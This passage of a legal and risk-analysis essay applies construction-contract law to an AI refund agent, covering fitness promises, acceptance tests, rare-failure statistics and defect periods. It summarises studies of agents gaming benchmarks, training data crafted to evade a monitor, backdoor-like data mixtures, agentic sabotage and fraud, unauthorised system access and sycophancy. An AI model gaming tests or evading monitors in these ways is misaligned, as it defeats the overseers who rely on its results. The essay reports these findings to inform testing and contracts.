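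Cases are harder when one firm both designs and builds something new. BICC designed and built a television mast, the first of its kind in the UK, which collapsed after ice built up on its supporting cables. The Independent Broadcasting Authority sued BICC and the main contractor, EMI, and in 1980 the House of Lords found that BICC had been negligent. The novelty of the mast did not excuse BICC's failure to think through the effect of ice. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether BICC had also promised that the mast would be fit for its purpose, but some commented on it. Minogue, a construction lawyer, recounts that Lord Scarman compared the mast to an article for sale and thought that a promise of fitness was "consistent with the statutory law regulating the sale of goods". isurv's *Independent Broadcasting Authority v EMI Electronics Ltd and BICC Construction Ltd*, a summary for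 surveyors, treats such a promise as the usual rule when a contractor designs what it builds.

The Court of Appeal took a different approach in 2012, after a fire at a popcorn factory. ADT had designed and installed a system to put out fires with carbon dioxide. According to Tolson, another construction lawyer, the system cost around £10,000 and the fire it failed to stop did £110 million of damage. The court held that a bespoke system, made of parts ADT had selected for the job, was not "goods", so ADT had promised only reasonable care in designing it.

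ADT accepted that its design had been negligent, but the standard of its duty still affected the damages. The factory's operator, Cadbury, had ignored its own property department's advice on fire prevention and had not installed sprinklers, so the court cut the damages by 75 per cent. *Liability for design of a system* (Lupton, 2014) explains that a client's own carelessness can reduce its damages if the contractor owed only reasonable care. If ADT had strictly promised a working system, Cadbury could have avoided the reduction. An electricity supplier that carelessly switched off a daily limit on refunds would have the same reason to want a strict promise.

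Minogue finds the fire case hard to reconcile with the mast case, since one could just as easily call the mast a system. In a talk on design liability, Robb (2016) cites an earlier judge who saw no good reason to hold a contractor's design to a lower standard than its materials. That seems the better view when a client buys one finished product and cannot tell a bad design from a bad part. But the fire case is more recent, and an agent built to order is more like the fire system than a box of valves. Tolson's rule of thumb is that a court is more likely to call a product a system if you have to ponder how it will perform, as you do with an AI agent more than with most products.

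### Hosted software

How software is delivered can also determine which promise the law implies. Under Sir Iain Glidewell's remark in the St Albans case, the buyer of a program would get a promise of fitness, but later English judges have treated downloads cautiously. SCL's *CJEU confirms downloaded software with perpetual licence is sale of goods* (2021) reports that the Court of Appeal refused to treat a download as a sale of goods under the rules protecting commercial agents. The UK Supreme Court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which decided otherwise in *The Software Incubator Ltd v Computer Associates (UK) Ltd* (2021). Geldards' *CJEU Decides Electronically Supplied Software can Constitute a Sale of Goods* explains that, on the court's reasoning, the supplier had transferred ownership of a copy by providing the download with a permanent licence.

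That reasoning gives little help to a client that uses a hosted agent, because the client gets no copy and no permanent licence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's 2026 statement also counts against the client, since the taskforce thinks that pure software and AI supplied as a service are unlikely to be "goods", according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026). But the taskforce was discussing product liability, not contracts of sale, and Burges Salmon notes that the Law Commission intends to review the status of pure software under the product liability statute. American courts have often treated packaged software as goods but tend to treat hosted software as a service.

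A client buying a hosted agent should therefore assume that the law will imply only a duty of reasonable care. The client can still negotiate for more, because a clearly written promise of a result binds the integrator whether it supplies goods or a service. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that AI as the subject of a contract "poses no special difficulty".

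### Careless work with a defensible result

The taskforce gives some idea of what reasonable care with AI involves. Mills & Reeve list ways a professional could be negligent, including failing to investigate a system before using it, understand its limits, test it for the task or keep suitable human oversight. A professional could also be negligent for not using AI where a competent colleague would have.

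Deloitte's work for the Australian government raises a simple question of care. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review its compliance framework and the related IT systems. The report, dated 4 July 2025, cited research papers that did not exist and, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune, included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. A corrected version replaced it on 26 September, according to a note in that version reproduced by Willison (2025). The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, under a licence held by the department, according to Malay Mail (2025). A department spokesperson told CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded just over A$97,000, about 22 per cent of the original contract value.

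Deloitte said that the substance and recommendations of the review had not changed. If that is right, the report may have been fit for its purpose despite being prepared carelessly, the reverse of what happened at Robin Rigg. The case for carelessness looks strong, because a competent consultant checks that a source exists before citing it. The department's licence for the tool hardly matters, since checking a footnote doesn't require access to a model. Fitness is more debatable, because a department can't safely rely on a report that contains an invented quotation from a judge. The refund doesn't establish what the law required, because the two sides agreed to it and no court ruled on either point.

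### Three promises for the refund agent

A promise that an agent will be "fit for purpose" does not specify how often the agent may fail. Lord Neuberger met a similar difficulty at Robin Rigg, since nobody can guarantee that a structure will survive 20 years at sea. He was inclined to read the paragraph as a promise that Højgaard had designed the foundations to last 20 years, subject to the risk of failure allowed under J101, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 a year. At one in 10,000, if that risk applies to each foundation separately, 60 sound foundations have about an 11 per cent chance of at least one failure in 20 years. He did not need to choose this reading because Højgaard was in breach either way. CMS's *MT Højgaard* points out that under both readings Højgaard promised a result, not just care.

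A judge dealing with an AI agent may have no standard from which to take an acceptable failure rate, so the contract should state one. The electricity supplier and its integrator might consider three promises:

1. The agent will never grant a refund that is not due under the refund policy.
2. In conversations of the kinds described in the schedule, the agent will grant a refund that is not due in no more than one conversation out of 20,000.
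3. The integrator will build the agent with the skill and care of a competent integrator.

| Promise | Who can meet it | How the supplier shows a breach | Does an alignment failure outside the refund figures count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Nobody, if the model decides on refunds | It produces one improper refund | No |
| One in 20,000 | An integrator that can test the agent and restrict its tools | It produces records of enough conversations of the described kinds | No |
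| Reasonable care | Any competent integrator | It shows what a competent integrator would have done, usually through an expert, and that this would have prevented the loss | Yes, if a competent integrator would have found and prevented it |

To have a 90 per cent chance of getting through a year's million conversations without an improper refund, the supplier's agent would have to fail no more than once in about 9.5 million conversations, about 475 times less often than it does now. An integrator that promises "never" can't plead later that the promise was impossible to keep. In 1885 a Scottish court held shipbuilders liable on their promise that a ship would carry 1,800 tons, although no ship built to the model that the customer had approved could have done so. It is sensible to promise "never" where ordinary code makes the decision. For example, an integrator can promise that the refund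 tool will never pay more than £200 without a staff member's approval, because the AI model does not control that limit.

The second promise needs more careful drafting because it could refer to the number of improper refunds that occur or to the agent's underlying rate, much as Højgaard's promise could have referred to how long the foundations lasted or to how well it had designed them. Suppose the agent's true rate is one in 20,000. It will average 50 improper refunds a year, but the number will exceed 50 by chance in nearly half of all years. An integrator that promised no more than 50 would then be in breach even though its agent was as good as it had said. A ceiling of 62 would reduce the chance of such a breach in any year to about 4 per cent. If the promise concerns the underlying rate, the parties also have to agree how many conversations are enough to prove it.

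The description of the conversations matters just as much. Suppose that one customer in 100 keeps arguing after a refusal, and the agent gives in to one in 200 of those customers, which produces the 50 improper refunds. If customers learn online that arguing works and three in 100 start doing it, there will be 150 improper refunds, costing £300,000, even though the agent hasn't changed. The integrator bears that risk if the promise covers ordinary traffic, but the supplier bears it if the promise covers only conversations with insistent customers, at a rate of one in 200. The second version seems fairer, because the integrator can test how the agent responds to an argument but can't control how many customers argue.

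The first two promises cover only bad behaviour that results in an improper refund. An agent would satisfy both if it refused every refund, or if it had learned to end arguments by falsely telling customers that their money was on its way. The promise of reasonable care is weaker but covers more, since a competent integrator would check whether an agent tells customers the truth. The supplier could combine the promises by asking for a stated rate for improper refunds, another for wrongly refused refunds, and a general promise that the agent will be reasonably fit to deal with customers honestly. It should add, as E.ON did, that the listed figures are minimum requirements. Otherwise the integrator will argue that it promised only those figures.

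### When the safety standard is wrong

An integrator could easily end up in Højgaard's position. Suppose its contract requires it to follow a recognised AI safety standard for testing whether customers can talk an agent into breaking its rules. The standard uses short test conversations, and the agent passes with an estimated failure rate of one in 20,000. Real customers argue for much longer, and the true rate turns out to be one in 2,000, a tenfold error like the one in J101. The agent grants 500 improper refunds in a year.

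If the integrator promised only reasonable care, it would probably owe nothing, as long as it had no reason to doubt the test. If it also promised a rate of one in 20,000 for conversations of any length, it would owe the supplier £900,000 for the 450 refunds above the promised 50. Its certificate of compliance would not help. DNV both wrote J101 and certified Højgaard's designs, so its approval was not an independent check on the formula. Similarly, an AI certifier that applies the same flawed test will repeat the flaw.

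Even a careful integrator can't always rely on common practice. Tolson describes a dispute over a block of flats in Knightsbridge, where pressure surges in the water system caused floods. The industry generally did not know of the risk, but Edwards-Stuart J, who later cleared Højgaard's design of negligence, held that the engineers should have foreseen it. The claimant still lost, because it had been advised to fit surge arresters and had not done so even after the flood. One difference between the cases may be that Højgaard had followed a specific published value, whereas the engineers had only overlooked the same danger as the rest of the industry. An integrator that follows a detailed test for persuasion is safer than one that never considered persuasion because its competitors didn't either.

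### What a strict promise costs

Contractors have good reasons to resist strict promises. A firm earning £10,000 from a fire system gains little by guaranteeing a factory against a £110 million fire. Jackson LJ's point about price applies more strongly to AI, because the failure rate is so uncertain. Suppose an integrator thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its agent fails once in 20,000 conversations and a 10 per cent chance that it fails once in 2,000. If it promises to cover every improper refund, its expected bill is £190,000 a year, nearly double the £100,000 it would expect if it were sure of the lower rate. It may add that to the price or decline to bid.

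Gaps in insurance make the problem worse. Professional indemnity policies, which cover firms against claims over their professional work, commonly exclude promises that go beyond reasonable care. RPC's *Contractors and Insurers beware* (2017) warned that the Højgaard decision should concern both contractors and insurers. A small integrator's uninsured promise may be worth very little when the supplier needs it.

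If the integrator refuses a strict promise, the supplier would bear the same uncertain loss, and it usually knows less about the agent's failure rate than the integrator that tested it. The supplier would also have to prove fault, which E.ON failed to do after a trial with experts on both sides. These points justify a strict promise for failures that the parties can define and count, with a cap on total liability if the integrator could not otherwise afford it. They are much weaker for behaviour that nobody has yet thought to measure, because the integrator cannot price that risk either. CMS's *Professional appointments* says that only extremely clear words will commit a professional to achieving a result, so the supplier should put the strict promise in the main conditions and not in a technical schedule. It should also keep a separate promise of reasonable care, because the integrator's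 insurer is more likely to pay a claim based on that.

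## Acceptance tests and what a pass proves

A promise about an agent's failure rate is of little use to the electricity supplier unless somebody checks the rate before the supplier pays. Construction and software contracts handle this through acceptance, the client's formal agreement that the work has passed its tests. Acceptance usually triggers payment and moves risk to the client. But the supplier's agent fails once in 20,000 conversations, so a test with far fewer conversations would probably miss the failure.

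### Handover under a FIDIC contract

FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, publishes standard contracts for large projects around the world. Its *Conditions of Contract for Plant and Design-Build* (2017), known as the Yellow Book, is for contractors that design what they build, as an integrator does. The client appoints an engineer to administer the contract.

Under clause 9.1, the contractor sends the engineer a detailed test programme at least 42 days before testing starts, and runs the tests in stages. Pre-commissioning tests check that each item can safely go on to the next stage. Commissioning tests check that the works operate safely and as specified under all available operating conditions. A trial operation then checks that they perform reliably, and the contractor may also have to show that they meet guaranteed performance figures. If the works fail, either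 the engineer or the contractor can require a repeat under clause 9.3. If they fail again, the engineer can order another test under clause 9.4, or reject the works if they are substantially useless to the client. The client can also ask to take the works as they are, with damages or a lower price.

Clause 10.1 entitles the contractor to a Taking-Over Certificate once the works have passed and it has supplied its records, manuals and any training. Small defects do not prevent this if the works are still safe to use for their purpose. If the engineer neither issues the certificate nor gives reasons for refusing within 28 days, the engineer loses the chance to object, provided the contractor has met the other conditions. Responsibility for looking after the works then passes to the client. The contractor can also claim half of the retention money, the part of the price the client has held back,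 and the other half when the defect period ends (clause 14.9).

Under clause 11.9, only the Performance Certificate counts as acceptance, not the earlier taking over. The engineer issues the certificate after the defect period, once the contractor has finished its repairs.

A client can also take over by accident. If it uses part of the works before the certificate is issued, that part generally counts as taken over under clause 10.2. Clause 10.3 has the same effect if the client holds up the tests for more than 14 days. Software contracts tend to use a shorter procedure. The client tests the product against agreed criteria for a fixed number of days, then signs a certificate that triggers a payment. Under many of these contracts, silence or live use counts as acceptance. An electricity supplier that put the refund agent on its website before finishing its tests might therefore accept it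 without meaning to.

### Conclusive certificates

Some certificates permanently settle whether the work met the contract, while others leave open latent defects, which a reasonable inspection at handover would not reveal. isurv's *East Ham Court v Bernard Sunley* describes a 1950 building contract with a certificate of the second kind. The architect's final certificate was conclusive except for defects that "a reasonable examination would not have disclosed". The contractors argued that the client's own professionals had supervised the whole job, but the House of Lords took the clause to mean an examination at the end of the work. The client could therefore still claim for a fault that only somebody watching the builders would have noticed.

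A later standard form turned out to be much harsher for clients. The Crown Estate's architects issued a final certificate for a London development on 2 December 1992, and the Crown Estate gave notice of arbitration over defects on 6 April 1993, according to a summary of *Crown Estate Commissioners v John Mowlen and Company Ltd* (1994). The notice came too late, and the Court of Appeal held that the certificate was conclusive evidence that the materials and workmanship had satisfied the architect, which freed the contractor from liability for defects in either. RWK Goodman's *Does The Conclusivity Of A JCT Final Certificate Unlawfully Fetter A Party's* (2015) gives 28 days as the usual time for challenging such a certificate. According to the trade magazine Building, the body responsible for the form was "suitably horrified" and narrowed the clause to what most of the industry had thought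 it meant.

Judges have read other forms just as strictly. isurv's *Matthew Hall Ortech Ltd v Tarmac Roadstone Ltd* reports a dispute over a process plant in which the High Court held the final certificate conclusive that all the work met the contract. The court disagreed with an arbitrator, who had decided that the certificate proved only that the contractor had repaired the known defects. isurv's *LB of Barking v Terrapin Construction* describes a clause that covered hidden and visible defects but not the contractor's responsibility for design. That limit could matter for AI, since most alignment failures resemble design faults. An integrator that wants its certificate to cover the agent's behaviour should say so expressly.

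The Yellow Book is closer to the 1950 contract. Godwin (2020), who helped draft the 2017 edition, notes that even the Performance Certificate does not end the contractor's potential liability, although the contract limits how long liability for plant lasts.

### The arithmetic of a clean test

Suppose the supplier and its integrator agree on a test of 3,000 conversations, a little more than one day's traffic, and the agent passes if it grants no improper refund. If the agent fails with probability *p* in each conversation, its chance of completing *n* conversations without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 20,000 has about an 86 per cent chance of passing. An agent that failed ten times as often would still pass 22 per cent of the time.

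The supplier doesn't know the true rate, so it has to reason backwards from the result. It can ask how high the rate could be before a clean test became a surprise, with only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p*, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley on what to conclude when nothing has gone wrong.

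For 3,000 clean conversations, the bound is one in 1,000. At a million conversations a year, the supplier can rule out, at that level of confidence, a yearly total above about 1,000 improper refunds, or £2 million. To lower the bound to one in 20,000, it needs about 60,000 clean conversations.

An integrator will probably fail a test of that size even if its agent performs as promised. An agent that fails on average once in 20,000 conversations has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 60,000 without a failure. An agent that fails a fifth as often would still pass only 55 per cent of the time. The parties can make the test fairer by lengthening it and allowing one failure. Over 95,000 conversations, an agent at the promised rate would still pass only 5 per cent of the time, but the better agent's chance would rise to about 75 per cent.

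The contract should also limit repeat tests. A pass on a repeat test is good evidence that a contractor has repaired a pump, but an agent can pass one by luck. If the integrator may repeat the 3,000-conversation test until it gets a clean result, an agent that fails once in 2,000 conversations has a 72 per cent chance of passing within five attempts, without any improvement. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that some AI agents given the task of reducing failures such as deception and flattery in other models resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score better by chance. The contract should count every attempt, or require a larger test after each failure.

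The upper bound is also a poor guide to price. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds can backfire when used in later decisions, and recommends using everything already known about the risk. The integrator in the earlier example saw a 10 per cent chance that its agent would fail once in 2,000 conversations rather than once in 20,000. After 3,000 clean conversations, the probability of the worse rate falls to about 3 per cent, and the expected cost of improper refunds falls from £190,000 a year to about £125,000. That is a worthwhile gain from a day's testing. Calculating the cost from the upper bound would instead give £2 million. The lower estimate depends on the starting probabilities, though, and the two sides may not agree on them.

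### Getting more from a small test

The cheapest way to improve an acceptance test is to test the kind of conversation in which failures happen. Only one in 100 of the supplier's customers keeps arguing after a refusal, so a test of 3,000 ordinary conversations includes about 30 arguments. If the tester stages only arguments, 600 conversations without an improper refund give the same assurance as 60,000 ordinary ones. This works only if the parties already know that arguing causes the improper refunds.

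*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test query by measuring how likely it is to cause a failure. A given argument might win a refund in one reply out of 500, so a single run would probably miss a failure that thousands of runs would expose. The researchers call this probability, *p*, the query's elicitation probability. They convert it into a score, −log(−log *p*), and find that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

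In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 per cent of the time. Across all the sizes tested, it was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

This is impressive for so small a sample, but a tenfold error matters a great deal in a contract. If an estimate of one failure in 20,000 were off by that much, it could mean five improper refunds a year or 500. The method mainly forecasts the worst query, while the supplier needs the total number of failures, so it is better suited to dangers where a single failure is a disaster. It also takes the least computation when the tester can read the probabilities that the model assigns to its words. An integrator whose API does not show them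 has to run each query many times.

The parties can also generate realistic examples of the failure to see what it looks like before launch. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for doing this, using behaviours that are easy to detect, such as profanity or a sudden change of language. No training method from earlier work beat a simple baseline, which samples the model repeatedly to collect real examples and then trains a copy of the model on them. Somebody therefore still has to find the first examples by repeated sampling, which takes many samples when a failure occurs once in 20,000 conversations.

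### When the test does not resemble use

The rule of three assumes independent trials and a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* states. The supplier's test conversations therefore have to resemble the ones its customers will have. If a tester writes 30 arguments and rewords each of them 100 times, the resulting 3,000 conversations are closer to 30 independent trials. Jones and colleagues make the same assumption, since they draw their test and deployment queries from the same source.

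The assumption that a product will keep behaving as it did in the acceptance test is weak for alignment failures, though it is reasonable for a pump, which will move the same amount of water next year. Customers may start arguing with the model more often, and they will share the arguments that work, while the test contains only those that somebody thought of beforehand. Long tasks also give a model opportunities to misbehave that short ones do not. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as autonomous agents in experiments. A test made up of single questions would have given those models no chance to do either. Models can also behave differently when a situation looks like a test.

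Testers can be wrong about the conditions of their own test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

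The value of a clean result therefore depends on how well reviewers detect failures. If reviewers of the refund agent's test conversations notice only half of the improper refunds, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, and the supplier needs 120,000 apparently clean conversations instead of 60,000. Refunds are fairly easy to check against a written policy, but misleading explanations of why the agent refused one are much harder to notice.

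### Inspecting the training data

Builders do not rely on final tests alone. FIDIC's training material (2023) lists six or seven stages at which its contracts deal with quality, including inspection during manufacture and again before the contractor covers the work up. An integrator that trains the model further on example conversations can similarly inspect those conversations before training. Two studies from late 2026 suggest that this inspection is a useful check but weak proof.

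In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write training examples intended to misalign a small research model. The examples had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its training data, and Claude could practise against that monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately made the game one-sided, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. The result therefore shows that such data exists, but not how often an integrator would come across it by accident. This result is more worrying for an integrator that buys data from someone who knows which monitor the integrator uses.

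In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of an assistant gaming the criterion for judging its work. Each example included an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers sometimes add such instructions so that a model will connect the bad behaviour with the instruction and behave normally without it. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7 per cent of unrelated questions when the instruction was present, compared with 4.3 per cent before training. When they replaced 80 per cent of the examples with harmless answers to similar tasks, given under an ordinary instruction, the rate under the grading-script instruction rose to 15.7 per cent, while the rate under the ordinary instruction stayed at about 4.5 per cent.

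The researchers' explanation is that the model cannot learn from the bad examples alone whether the behaviour goes with the type of task or the special instruction, because the two always appear together. Adding harmless examples of the same type of task without the instruction lets the model learn that the behaviour depends on the instruction. Unrelated data had less effect, and mathematics problems had none. The experiments used small models and purpose-built data, so the size of the effect in a commercial product is unknown.

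A mixture of training data could produce a bad agent even if each batch passed its own inspection. Suppose the integrator trains the refund agent on old call-centre transcripts, and those from a careless team all carry the same tag. The agent might learn to be careless only when the tag appears. Tests without the tag would then miss the problem, so test conversations should have exactly the same format as live ones, including any tags and hidden instructions.

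Better inspection of training data may help. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) has a model judge whether training on many rows like a given one would contribute to misalignment, which is a better question than whether the row looks harmful. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) measures how each example would push the model's weights, and it processed all 939,343 examples of a training set in about an hour on eight high-end chips. An integrator with only API access could not do this on the model itself. Both methods score examples one at a time, so they may not catch an effect that depends on the mixture. Removing the visibly bad parts may not be enough either. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), misalignment remained after researchers filtered harmful actions out of agent training data.

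### What a pass should settle, and who should test

Acceptance can fairly rule out later complaints about any fault the agreed tests could have found. If the refund tool has no £200 limit, or the agent is using last year's refund policy, a few checks will show it, and a supplier that signs anyway should not raise it later. The same applies to failures that appeared in the test and that the supplier accepted in return for a lower price.

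For rare failures, the old building contract's exception for defects that a reasonable examination would miss can be expressed in numbers. The certificate could be conclusive only for failure rates that the test had at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting, in the kinds of conversation that it covered. After a clean test of 3,000 ordinary conversations, the certificate would be conclusive that the agent does not fail more than once in 1,000 such conversations. The supplier could still claim if the rate turned out to be one in 2,000, or if the agent failed only when a particular tag appeared. Integrators will object that this leaves them exposed after handover. They can reduce that exposure by testing more, and the defect period can limit how long it lasts. A fully conclusive certificate would make the supplier bear a risk that its test could not have revealed.

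The supplier and the integrator should design the tests together, because the supplier knows its customers and the integrator knows how models fail. But the integrator should not see the final test conversations in advance. Under the Yellow Book, the contractor runs its own tests on completion, which is safe enough for a pump because it can't be trained to pass a test. Some of the AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* built training data to imitate the benchmark that would score them, and an integrator under pressure to get paid might do the same. The supplier, or a tester that both sides trust, should therefore write and run the final conversations and keep them secret. Clause 12.1 of the Yellow Book is a precedent, since it has the client carry out any tests after completion and both parties evaluate the results.

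The most useful test would probably be a trial operation in which the agent handles the supplier's real customers while staff approve every refund before payment. At a million conversations a year, a trial of 60,000 would take about three weeks and include around 600 arguments with customers. Under Clause 9.1, trial operation does not count as taking over, and the supplier's contract should include the same rule so that live use does not become acceptance.

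The integrator should include the cost of the agreed tests in its price and pay for repeats when the agent fails, much as the party responsible for a defect pays for repeat tests under clause 11.6. If the supplier wants more certainty than the contract promised, it should pay for the extra test conversations. The supplier knows that each improper refund costs £2,000, so it can best judge when further testing would cost more than the failures it might find.

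## Defect periods after handover, and models that change

A test of 3,000 conversations will usually miss a failure that happens once in 20,000, so the electricity supplier needs some protection after it has accepted the agent. Construction contracts provide this through a defect period, a fixed time after handover in which the contractor must return and fix defects. This suits an AI agent in one respect, because faults show up much sooner in an agent that handles thousands of conversations a day than in a roof. But unlike a roof, the model inside an agent can change, or stop working altogether, before the defect period is over.

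### The first year

FIDIC's Yellow Book sets a defects period of one year unless the parties choose another. Contracts from JCT, which publishes many of Britain's standard building contracts, default to six months, though many clients ask for 12. NEC contracts, which are common in British public works, leave the period blank, and the parties often fill in 52 weeks. NEC contracts also set a shorter deadline, usually a few weeks, for correcting each defect once the contractor knows about it.

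When the client or its engineer reports a defect, the contractor returns to repair it. Under the Yellow Book, the contractor pays if its own design, materials or workmanship caused the defect, and can generally charge for other repairs as extra work. An electricity supplier that calls its integrator back over improper refunds should therefore expect an argument about who chose the model. If the contractor does not return, the client can hire another firm and charge the contractor for the repair. The client can also have the defects period extended by up to two years if a defect prevents it from using the works as intended.

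The contractor has a right as well as a duty to make these repairs, since it can usually do them more cheaply than another firm. In Pearce & High v Baxter (1999), homeowners had not reported some defects to their builder during the defects period. The Court of Appeal let them claim, but for no more than the repairs would have cost the builder. Similarly, an electricity supplier that found a fault in its agent and paid a rival integrator to rebuild it, without telling the original integrator, might recover only a small part of the bill.

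Retention money is usually only a few per cent of the price. If the agent cost £200,000 and the supplier held back 5 per cent, it would still hold half of that, £5,000, during the defect period. That would cover two and a half improper refunds. The integrator might come back and fix a bug to collect the £5,000, but the money would not cover a serious failure.

When the defect period ends, the contractor no longer has to come back to fix defects, but it usually remains liable for those that were already there. In *Brenda Vainker & Anor v Marbank Construction Limited & Ors* (Jefford, 2024), the contract for a new house in Twickenham had a 12-month defect period. The contract administrator certified completion in May 2014, and the owners sued in May 2020, five years after the period had ended. They were still in time against the builder because the contract was under seal, which in England allows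 12 years for a claim instead of the usual six. A contract claim against the architect over its design was too late because the builder had received the architect's construction drawings in February 2013, more than seven years before the owners sued.

Those deadlines are limitation periods, set by law, and they determine how long a client has to start a claim. A defect period determines how long the contractor must return to do repairs. Under a maintenance contract, the client pays a fee for upkeep whether or not anything was wrong at handover. A guarantee promises a result for a stated time. A roofer who guarantees a dry building for ten years has promised much more than one who must mend any leaks reported in the first year.

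Many software contracts set a "warranty period" of 30 to 90 days and make repair during that period the client's only remedy. A client that signs such a contract gives up the later claim for hidden defects that a building owner would normally keep.

### A longer deadline for unsafe homes

Legislatures can also change the deadlines after the work is finished. The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017, and inspectors then found dangerous cladding and other hidden faults in many more blocks of flats. Flat owners often had no contract with the firms responsible, and many had run out of time to sue. The Defective Premises Act 1972 required anyone who took on work for a new home to see that the home would be fit to live in, but it gave owners only six years from completion to sue. In the Building Safety Act 2022, Parliament extended this to 15 years for future claims and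 30 years for claims that had arisen before the Act took effect.

The 2022 Act also created a claim against companies that make or sell construction products. A manufacturer can be liable if it broke the product rules, marketed the product misleadingly or made something inherently defective, and this helped to make a home unfit to live in. The owner needs no contract with the manufacturer. Claims over cladding can reach back 30 years. An equivalent law for AI would let a client or an outsider sue the model provider directly, rather than only the integrator.

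The change was hard on firms that had set their prices and bought their insurance on the assumption that old jobs were closed. As a safeguard, Parliament required courts to dismiss a revived claim if hearing it would breach the defendant's human rights. A legislature would probably need a similar disaster before it reopened old AI contracts. Improper refunds are not comparable, but an AI product that had endangered people unnoticed for years would be a closer parallel.

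Long deadlines are also less useful if the evidence disappears. An engineer can open up a wall after 30 years, but a client may be unable to test a model that has been withdrawn. Anthropic withdrew Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, one year after the date in the model's technical name, according to its *Model deprecations*. It has committed to keeping the weights of its old models for the long term, but a client with a claim would need access to them.

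### What three weeks of use can show

The electricity supplier's agent handles about 60,000 conversations in 22 days. If someone checks the outcomes, these conversations provide as much evidence as the large acceptance test that the parties could not afford. The supplier has to organise the checks itself, because customers won't report improper refunds.

Staff can check for improper refunds without reading all 60,000 conversations. If the agent grants a refund in one conversation out of 50, they can compare the 1,200 payments with the refund policy, which takes 100 hours at five minutes each. If they instead read a random tenth of all conversations, they would read 6,000 and find only about a tenth of the improper refunds. But staff can't tell from payment records which customers the agent misled or wrongly refused, so they should also read a sample of conversations to look for those cases.

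An agent that fails once in 20,000 conversations will grant about three improper refunds in 22 days, and one that fails once in 2,000 will grant about 30. If the contract promised the lower rate, three improper refunds are not a defect. The parties could agree that the integrator must return to fix the agent if it grants ten or more in 22 days. An agent that met the promised rate would reach ten in about one 22-day period in 900, while the worse agent would almost always reach it.

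The contract should also allow time to check repairs. If the integrator rewrites the agent's instructions in the last week of the defect period, the period will end before the supplier can tell whether the change worked. Contracts for industrial plant sometimes start a new defect period for a part the contractor replaces. The supplier could similarly ask for another 22 days after each repair.

A one-year defect period is too short to reliably reveal the rarest failures. A failure that happens once in two million conversations has about a 39 per cent chance of appearing in the first year. The supplier should therefore refuse any clause that ends its claims for hidden defects when the defect period ends.

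### The GPT-4o update

This arithmetic assumes that the supplier is still using the model it accepted. But a model can change quickly, as ChatGPT's did in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

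OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update. It did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

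Suppose the supplier's agent had received a similar update that made the model more inclined to agree with users and ten times as likely to be talked into an improper refund. Over four days, the agent handles about 11,000 conversations. It would have granted five or six improper refunds in that time, costing about £11,000, compared with the usual one every week or so. The acceptance test would not have caught the problem, because the agent used a different model when it passed.

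OpenAI first changed the instructions, which an integrator can also do, and then restored the old version of the model, which only a provider can do. It could also see complaints from all its users at once, while a single client with five unusual refunds might have put them down to chance.

An integrator can largely avoid such surprises by requesting a fixed version of a model. Providers also offer aliases, which are general names that move to a new model without any change to the integrator's code. Google Cloud says its aliases always point to the latest stable model. Google changed the model behind one alias in January 2026 and again in May, according to its Gemini release notes. Microsoft, which hosts models from OpenAI and others, promises that the weights of a fully released model will not change and that security patches to the surrounding software will not affect its answers.

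A model version that does not change also keeps its faults. If the accepted version gives in to insistent customers, it will keep doing so until the provider withdraws it.

### Retired models and forced replacements

Fixed versions of a model do not last long compared with a building. The main providers publish these terms for ordinary retirements, and most make exceptions for safety or legal problems.

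| Provider | Notice before retirement | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
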